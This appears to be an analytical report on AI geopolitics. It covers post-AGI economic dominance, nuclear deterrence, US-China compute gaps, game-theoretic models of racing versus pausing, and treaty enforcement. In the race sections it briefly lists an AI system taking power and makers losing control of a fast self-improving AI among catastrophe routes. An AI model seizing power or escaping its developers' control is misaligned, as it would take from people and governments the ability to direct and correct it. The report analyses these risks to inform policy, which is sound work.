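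Growth might also speed up as an economy gets larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson argues that after AGI a country can invest its output in more AI and robots, which are in effect more workers, and these produce more output. He gives each country the same equation,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. With k at 0.02, an economy of size 2 starts out growing by 4 per cent a year and an economy of size 1 by 2 per cent. After 20 years the larger one is six times the size of the smaller, and after 24 years it is 26 times the size. The equation gives it infinite output in year 25, so it can only describe the period before physical limits take hold.

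### What could stop the leader

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it traded with nobody. If the other countries trade among themselves, they grow as one economy, and a bloc with 75 per cent of world output would outgrow a country with 25 per cent. The leader therefore has to reach more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

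But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, leaving the leader's share unchanged. This assumption favours the leader, because such a break would probably hurt some countries much more than others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

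Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt inventions without having to make them. AI companies reveal a lot even when they try not to, since rivals can train models on a product's answers and customers can take a robot apart. The leader's own firms would also spread the technology by competing for foreign business. An American AI might direct workers in existing German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson thinks preventing the spread would take an unusually determined and coordinated effort, which might come from an alliance of democracies trying to exclude authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized power.

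A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become much rarer once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is plausible for methods that stay inside a data centre, but less convincing for goods that companies sell by the million.

Countries that join an alliance to outgrow everyone else might also worry that some of their allies will later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would deter an alliance with a shared ideology or a single country, whose government can stop part of it from breaking away.

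Rivals that couldn't keep up might try to slow the leader by hacking its data centres, stealing its models or bombing its chip factories. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, so threats of retaliation do little to deter such attacks. The leader could hide and protect its facilities, or share enough of the benefits that its rivals would prefer to leave it alone.

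Limited land and energy could also slow growth. At 20 per cent a year, output grows about fiftyfold in 22 years. The United States uses roughly a seventh of the world's electricity. If its electricity use grew as fast as its output, by then it would need about seven times what the whole world uses today. It could use power more efficiently, but it might still have to buy land, minerals or energy abroad, which could give the sellers bargaining power.

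Davidson suggests that the leader could eventually look to space for resources, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get 60 per cent of those resources, or nearly all of them if whoever arrives first can keep the rest out. Without new resources, the leader would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others would catch up. Claiming even a proportionate share of the resources in space while it was ahead could make its temporary lead permanent.

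### The first AGI project as a world government

Outgrowing the world takes decades at the rates in the table. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a faster route to dominance. The obvious choice for whom the first AGI should obey is the board of the project that built it. If that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. The board would then in effect govern the world, even if nobody had planned that, and it could choose whether to hand power back.

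The argument holds only if AI does what its makers intend. Progress must also be very fast, continue for a long time and require little from outsiders, and MacAskill accepts that nobody knows whether these conditions will be met. If other developers catch up within months, or factories take years to build, the project will be rich and influential but won't rule anyone.

Much also depends on who runs the project. A company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government is much stronger at first and can take it over. Davidson finds that a company would need extremely fast construction to outgrow the rest of the world economically. If it began with $1 trillion of machines and buildings and doubled them every month, it would pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months. With yearly doubling, which Davidson originally thought more likely just after AGI,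 it would take nearly nine years. He has since revised the estimate in the company's favour.

If a single government ran an AI project, other countries could restrain it by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chip factories until they received a copy of the model. They would have less leverage over a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill still prefers a coalition, because its members could resist if one of their governments became authoritarian.

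MacAskill also tentatively suggests that democracies should run the project under temporary rules, with a fixed date for renegotiating them, and that each country's voting power should be fixed and weighted. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. He gives several reasons for leaving out authoritarian countries, including a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the likely members of a coalition.

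Countries excluded from the project may expect to live under someone else's world government, which gives them a reason to steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack. MacAskill wants the project to offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. But the project faces the same commitment problem as a king whose merchants won't invest because he could seize their wealth. If it were strong enough to rule the world, it could break its promises with few consequences, so outsiders would need some protection that it couldn't later take away.

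### Several lasting centres of power

Nuclear weapons might provide that protection. In a chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state conquer a nuclear-armed state. Until 1945, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's cities, so the country with the larger economy usually had the advantage. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it too dangerous to invade, and would do so even for a country with 90 per cent of world output.

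To escape nuclear deterrence, the leading state would need a first strike that destroyed nearly all of a rival's weapons, or an almost perfect defence. A first strike has to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps could fail, and nobody can rehearse them together. A defence has to cope with decoys, missiles that change course and smuggled bombs. Fearon admits having no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but doubts that such an AI is worth planning around.

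This protects states with secure nuclear weapons, mainly their vital interests. It doesn't stop a leading state from dominating trade, bullying countries without such weapons or taking disputed territory on the margins. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still attack to prevent that loss, as Mueller warns.

Some people think that several centres of power would also be safer. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that the United States and China will regulate AI together only if they are roughly equal. Its evidence is that nuclear weapons have been used in war only when a single state had them, and that the superpowers negotiated controls after the Soviet Union caught up. But during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so each side seems to have held back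 because the other could badly hurt it. If so, China might not need AI as good as America's to have a say in how the world governs the technology.

### Simulations to 2050

ISS African Futures uses the International Futures model, which covers 188 countries, to simulate how power might shift by 2050. Its four scenarios differ in whether the world becomes more connected or more divided, and in whether governments put sustainability ahead of short-term growth.

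| Scenario | World economy in 2050 | Average yearly growth | China passes the US on the Global Power Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable World | $231 trillion | 3.0% | 2040 |
| Growth World | About the same | About 3% | 2040 |
| Divided World | $186 trillion | 2.1% | About 2037 |
| World at War | $152 trillion | 1.3% | By 2035 |

When China overtakes the United States, if it does, depends heavily on which index is used. The Global Power Index combines many measures, including military spending, technology, alliances and the number of working-age people above the poverty line, with weights that experts helped to set. A second index takes a plain average of each country's share of embassies, military spending, nuclear weapons, trade, and GDP multiplied by GDP per person. China doesn't pass the United States on this index before 2050 in any scenario. A third index measures how much influence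 one country can have over another through links such as trade, aid and arms sales. The United States stays ahead on it until 2050, though its lead shrinks fastest in the Growth World.

The second index also fits poorly with Fearon's argument. When more states acquire nuclear weapons in the Divided World, North Korea's score falls because it has a smaller share of the total, although invading it is no less dangerous than before.

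AI is almost absent from the simulations. The model uses investment in information and communication equipment to represent technology, and the team discusses AI separately as perhaps the least predictable factor. Even in the model's fastest scenarios, growth is only 3 per cent a year, the same rate as for the countries left behind in the growth example. An analyst can use the results as a baseline where AI changes little and measure the effect of an AI boom against it.

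### Why a coming shift can lead to war

A gradual shift like those in the simulations gives governments time to adjust, but a sudden one may not, even if both sides know exactly how strong they are and neither wants to fight. Fearon shows this with a model of two states that each year divide something worth 1, such as influence over a region. Each year the rising state, A, proposes a division, which B can accept or answer with war. A would win a war with probability p₁ this year and a higher probability, p₂, from next year on. The winner takes everything in all later years, and fighting reduces B's payoff by C. Both states value next year's gains at a fraction δ (delta) of this year's, so having everything for good is worth 1/(1 − δ).

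If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − C

From next year A will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which is a share of p₂ + C(1 − δ). To keep the peace, A could give B everything this year, but it can't bind itself for later years. The most B can get by accepting is therefore

1 + δ(1 − p₂ − C(1 − δ))/(1 − δ)

B fights if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and simplifying gives the condition for war:

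δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched this year, δ is 0.9 and C is 1.

| | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning from next year | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| What B expects from fighting now | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Share A will demand from next year | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Most B can get by accepting | 4.15 | 1.90 |
| Result | A bargain is possible | B attacks |

The war leaves both sides worse off. If it also reduces A's payoff by 1, each side can expect 4 from fighting, while an even split every year would give each 5. B would accept that split if it could trust A to keep to it. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not an attack by A.

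In this example, B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise above about 57 per cent. That threshold is low because A gets all the benefit of avoiding war in later years. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows more generally that bargaining must fail if power shifts in one period by more than the total that both sides would save by not fighting. With the same numbers, and a war that reduces each side's payoff by 1, this second threshold is about 77 per cent. Between the two thresholds, peace depends on which side has more bargaining power in later negotiations.

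The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning a war rose from 50 to 80 per cent in ten yearly steps of three points, B would have no reason to attack in any year. In the growth example at the start, the leader's share of world output never rises by more than four points a year. If its chance of winning a war matched that share, which is a big simplification, the shift would be too slow to cause a war with these values of δ and C. A secret breakthrough that changed the military balance within a year might be fast enough to cause one.

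B's decision also depends on how much damage a war would do to it. With the same starting odds, B would never attack if that damage exceeded 4, however much power was about to shift, because A can always offer it 1 this year. A nuclear war would be far more damaging than that. A declining state may well prefer sabotage, which would do it far less damage but usually only delays the shift.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war. Secrecy can add to the danger. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing its plans. Governments that hide their best AI systems could face the same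 difficulty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that fear of a rival's growing strength and secrecy about capabilities both create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence.

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. A country that leads in AI could do something similar by sharing chips or models, as long as the recipients could keep using them even if relations soured.

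### How far apart the United States and China are

No single number describes the gap, and the available measures disagree about how large it is.

| Measure | United States | China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| AI chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Other makers, and the countries that buy the chips |
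| Capacity of one very large data centre | 100 (Colossus 2) | 7 (Horinger) | All other sites |
| Time lag of the best models | – | About 7 months | Unreleased models, and how many copies each side can run |

The first and third rows come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, and the second from its report on Huawei. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's computing power against that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts divide the chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. This ratio can understate or overstate a chip's performance in practice. One version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many operations per second as an H100 but moves data to and from memory about as fast, so the ratio understates its performance on work that depends on memory speed. But Epoch AI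 thinks Huawei's less mature software wastes more of its chips' power, which would make the ratio too high.

Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. American totals can also mislead, because much of the compute doesn't go into the most advanced models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

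The gap in models is much smaller. ISS African Futures puts it at seven months, or 2.7 per cent in performance, and calls this parity. But at the pace METR measured between March 2024 and February 2026, a model seven months ahead can handle software tasks about five times as long. Countries with near-equal models can also differ greatly in what they can do with them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument, citing America's much larger stock of chips, while predicting that China would match American models that year.

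Chips may not remain China's main constraint. Huawei lacks the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI expects its output to stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. But American export policy could quickly ease the shortage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. China also has an advantage in electricity, and its rapidly growing power supply could help it narrow the gap (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*).

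### Middle powers and poorer countries

If the United States has 72 per cent of recent AI compute and China about 10, all other countries share the remaining 18. Some of them control things the leaders need. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. This gives them influence over the terms of their access to AI, but only until someone else learns to make the same thing. A government in this position would do better to bargain early and ask for something it can keep, such as data centres on its own soil.

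A middle power without such an industry benefits from having more than one AI supplier. Davidson notes that a single American company with the best AI could charge German manufacturers nearly everything they gained from using it. If several companies competed, the manufacturers might keep most of the gain. The medium-sized country considering a limit on training should therefore check whether the limit would leave it with only one supplier.

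India has the most freedom of action in the ISS simulations. It ranks third in power behind the United States and China in every scenario, and could shift the balance between them by siding with either. It ranks tenth in influence abroad in 2025 and fifth or sixth in 2050. The European Union's combined strength would let it act as a third centre of power, but only if its members agree on how to use it.

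The African Union's combined share of world power rises to between 5 and 8 per cent by 2050, mainly because its population is growing. The AI models in earlier sections give reason to doubt that gain. The Global Power Index counts working-age people as a source of strength, but if machines can do their work, a young population may add much less to a country's income and power. Minerals and land would keep their value, although many poorer countries have gained little from exporting minerals.

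Relations between the large powers also affect poorer countries, which can do little to change them. ISS African Futures' *Africa in the World* uses the same four scenarios to examine the continent's prospects. The Growth World, which rests on a bargain between the United States and China, produces about as much output as the Sustainable World but leaves 315 million more people in extreme poverty in 2050, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. An agreement between the two powers could therefore keep the peace but do little for the poorest countries, unless it gave them a share of the gains.

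## Finding out whether rivals race or hold back

An agreement on AI between the United States and China would be easier to reach if each country preferred holding back to racing. Racing here means developing AI faster but less safely to finish before a rival. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when a self-interested country would race.

### Setting up a race game

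The analyst lists the choices open to each country, the outcomes they can lead to, what each outcome is worth, and what each country believes about the risks and about its rival. The analyst then looks for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither country would gain by switching alone.

Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, they get 5 each. A disaster costs both of them 10. A lone racer always finishes first, but it causes a disaster with probability r. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the risk is still r because only the winner's system matters. One country's expected payoffs are then:

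| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −10r |
| Race | 10(1 − r) − 10r = 10 − 20r | 5(1 − r) − 10r = 5 − 15r |

If the rival holds back, racing brings no gain once 5 ≥ 10 − 20r, which means r ≥ 0.25. At lower risks, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. For other payoffs, the threshold is

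r = (W − M) / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning, M the value of mutual restraint and D the cost of a disaster.

Even past the threshold, both countries may still race, because mutual racing is stable too. If the rival races, racing yields 5 − 15r and holding back yields −10r, so racing is better at any risk below 100 per cent. A country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if its rival causes a disaster. A game with these two equilibria is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who settle for hares if they doubt each other.

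Each country's choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Holding back is the better choice if that probability is above (1 − r)/(3r). At a risk of 30 per cent, a country has to be 78 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, even though mutual restraint would give it 5 and mutual racing only 0.5. At 40 per cent it has to be 50 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent, 33 per cent sure.

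These results assume that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer separately had probability r of causing a disaster, the risk when both race would be 1 − (1 − r)². Mutual racing would then stop being stable once r passed one third, and each country would hold back whatever it expected the other to do. Trust would matter only when r was between 25 and 33 per cent.

### Closeness, hostility and information

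*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model on which many later ones are based. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the winner avoids a disaster, its payoff is 1 and every other team's is 1 − e. If a disaster occurs, every team's payoff is 0. The variable e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

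If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team could gain by cutting its own and overtaking. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

The average risk depends on how far capabilities vary. In the table they vary between 0 and 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

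| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams raises the risk, and adding more teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is, which suggests that countries should keep their progress secret.

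Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on the highest score always winning. In their version, team 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the scores, e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and 98 per cent when m is 20. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety buys little, so teams don't do it. Information also has two effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart relax, while those who learn that they are close cut corners. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when leads are very decisive.

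The Manhattan Project shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can fuel a race. Its scientists raced partly because they feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later regretted having encouraged the work because Germany never came close to building one. But decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. If AI advances mainly by adding compute to known methods, publishing exact capabilities may be riskier than it was in the 1940s.

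In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies publish their capabilities and still spend heavily on safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict. Less reassuringly, Miles Brundage notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow for weaker safeguards if competitors weaken theirs. Both can be true, because a company can spend heavily on safety while keeping the option to cut it.

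A large lead doesn't always reduce the danger either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a wider gap can make disaster more likely.

### Repetition and sabotage

Countries can change course many times before AGI arrives. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start with a game that countries play once. Being first is worth A and being second B. A country that accelerates alone leaves its cautious rival with a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. Any acceleration costs both countries c in expected harm. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

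(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the left side is 3. With c at 1, both countries accelerate.

In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p, and a country that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate for good from the next round. If ordinary AI profits are the same whatever the countries do, restraint holds when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

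With the same numbers, both countries hold back as long as the chance of AGI in the next round is below one third. Above that, the possible prize outweighs the threat of later punishment. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other accelerates, which depends on verification.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier result by giving the United States and China the option of sabotage. In the simplest game, cooperation produces the most growth, but both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate for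 both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

Analysts shouldn't assume that repetition favours cooperation, because it does in Abraham and colleagues' game but has the opposite effect in Root's. The threat of punishment works only if the victim will still be able to carry it out, and a wonder weapon or a preemptive strike might prevent that.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. They set the value of safely winning a race to superintelligence at 1 and let the cost of losing control of it, C, be any amount. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. Their game has four possible "worlds":

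- **Preemption:** both countries race.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.

W is now the advantage of winning over losing, from 0 to 1, and σ (sigma) measures technological uncertainty. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give:

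| Assumptions | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing pays even against a racer if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefits (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, mutual restraint is possible once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but countries can still get stuck in a race until losing control is 8.9 times as bad. In this model, a country that pauses may still win, and its system is then safe, so if C is high enough, the country is better off pausing even against a racer. In Abraham and colleagues' game, one racer is enough to cause the full harm, so a country never benefits from pausing alone.

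Suppose one country has a clear lead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and the other assumptions are as in the first row. The laggard then joins a pause only if C is at least 3.6. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Above 3.6, the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome and neither country has to trust the other.

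If a disaster means human extinction, few people would put C below 3.6. The 15 per cent is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers' fears about advanced AI, but those surveys don't measure how much a pause would reduce the risk. If a pause reduced it only to 10 per cent, pausing would be worth much less.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still race. Two of the paper's seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. This affiliation is a reason to check the inputs to the paper's algebra, though not to reject the algebra itself.

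### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. If AGI is feasible soon, the first country to control it might automate most work, speed up weapons research and gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. A country that kept pace would have its own advanced AI to deter its rival from using such a lead, while one that held back would depend on its rival's goodwill, possibly permanently.

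A rival's goodwill is hard to judge because much of AI progress consists of code and data that outsiders can't see, and a country can promise to hold back while it continues to race. In 2025 the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. An American pause would not have stopped that investment. In the stag hunt, a country that doubts its rival enough should race even if it would much prefer mutual restraint.

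Delay also postpones the benefits of AGI, which might cure diseases and make people far richer, and people who die waiting would never receive them. Suppose two countries would get 5 each from AGI and lose 10 each in a disaster, and that benefits lose 5 per cent of their value with each year of delay. Waiting five years would reduce each country's benefit by about 1.1. Removing a disaster risk of r is worth 15r to each country, so even a five-year delay that made AGI completely safe would be worthwhile only if the risk was above about 7.5 per cent.

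Speed might also improve safety. Researchers may learn more about controlling advanced AI by studying capable systems than weak ones, and capable systems could do some of the research themselves. Sarah Kreps adds that before AGI arrives, states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba in the early nuclear age. She argues that faster development would shorten this period of uncertainty, provided governments could see rivals' test results and roughly how much compute they used. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

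### The case against racing

A catastrophe would harm the winner of an AI race as well as the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways advanced AI could cause one: an AI system takes power, someone misuses one, a country attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI, repeated disruptions bring down society, or people gradually hand over control. If each had an independent 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 14 per cent. Making AI do what its developers intend would directly address only the first.

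Racing would also make safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous system helps only if the developer can stop without losing too much ground, and in a race it can't. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it. Laws and international talks would be even harder to speed up than research.

Winning the race might not bring a lasting advantage either. A lead of a few months may not be enough to dominate rivals, particularly those with nuclear weapons. Rivals could also erode the lead by theft, copying or sabotage, and AI companies' security in 2025 was much too weak to stop a determined state. An AI that improved itself very quickly might create a larger lead, but its makers would be more likely to lose control of it.

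Brundage disputes Kreps's case for speed. Competition tempts companies to cut corners, and rapid change makes international crises more likely. Racing also gives countries a reason to hide their progress, which would remove the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on. Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so the case for shortening the wait is weaker if AGI arrives much sooner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by revising one country's payoffs in three steps:

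| Outcome | Pro-racing view | Add the risks | Doubt the prize | Add gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. In the third column, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better reply to a cautious rival only in the last step, when cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as shared safety research. Even then, according to the table, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they think that such certainty is unrealistic and that racing would itself provoke the rival.

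They also deny that the United States and China were in a race to AGI in July 2025, citing low government investment, researchers who moved between countries, and models that anyone could download. This is some evidence that restraint was still possible, but companies can race without government money. A country that holds back would also need a way to influence a rival that doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects, which could lead to war, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible.

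Governments can take some precautions that would help whether or not a rival races. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow AI down. These precautions wouldn't by themselves stop an American company from building something dangerous.

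### How race models mislead

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but American developers also compete with each other. Two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma while both governments preferred restraint. A government can change its own companies' incentives by law, but not a foreign rival's. A president facing voters within four years may also value an early success more than the country does.

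The payoffs are invented, and small changes can reverse the result. In the worked example, mutual restraint became stable at a risk of 25 per cent. If the payoff from a disaster were −100 instead of −10, the threshold would fall to 4.5 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 5 to one country, perhaps because it expected the other to get most of the benefits, the threshold for that country would rise to 35 per cent. An analyst should report the range of payoffs over which a conclusion holds.

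Adding players makes trust harder. With r at 30 per cent, a country in the example had to be 78 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If it faced three rivals and was 90 per cent sure of each, the chance that all three would hold back would be only 73 per cent (0.9³, if they decide independently), so it would race. The medium-sized country considering a limit on training isn't one of the racers, but it could make racing less rewarding, for example by refusing to host a racer's data centres.

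Finally, most of the models assume that everyone knows the risk and agrees on it. Suppose one country in the example thinks the risk is 10 per cent and the other thinks it is 40 per cent. The optimistic country races whatever its rival does. The worried country would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too, because it expects −1 from racing and −4 from holding back. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race that the other believes has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If joint research persuaded the optimistic country that the risk was 40 per cent, both could hold back, provided each thought the other was at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

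## Testing whether an agreement would hold

Two governments that agree about the danger of racing can still distrust each other, because each might gain by cheating later. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but no world authority could make either of them keep a promise that came out of it. A limit on AI would therefore have to be self-enforcing, which means that each party finds it in its own interest to join and comply.

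Much of the theory of such agreements comes from environmental treaties, where a country that stays out still benefits from the cleaner air. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to make it in countries' interest to join and to comply, while also requiring a large change in behaviour. Nearly every country has joined the United Nations climate convention and all of them comply, but the convention doesn't require anyone to cut emissions.

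### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. It is one of the few environmental treaties that have clearly changed what states do.

Suppose that giving up ozone-depleting chemicals costs a country 3, and that its own cuts bring it only 1 in health benefits because most of the benefit goes to other countries. It loses 2 by joining a treaty to cut them, so it stays out. If staying out also costs it 4 in lost trade, it joins. The Montreal Protocol used a similar incentive. Its members agreed not to trade the chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Rich members also paid poorer members' compliance costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer members had looser limits at first but had to meet the same final limits.

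Members never had to impose the trade ban. Other countries believed the threat because carrying it out would have helped the members, who would otherwise have lost production to countries without limits. Many punishments don't benefit the countries that impose them. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeds its limit has to make up the excess later, plus 30 per cent. But each country has to consent to its next limit, so it can escape the penalty by demanding a generous one. The United States never joined, and Canada joined but was 30 per cent above its target in 2005.

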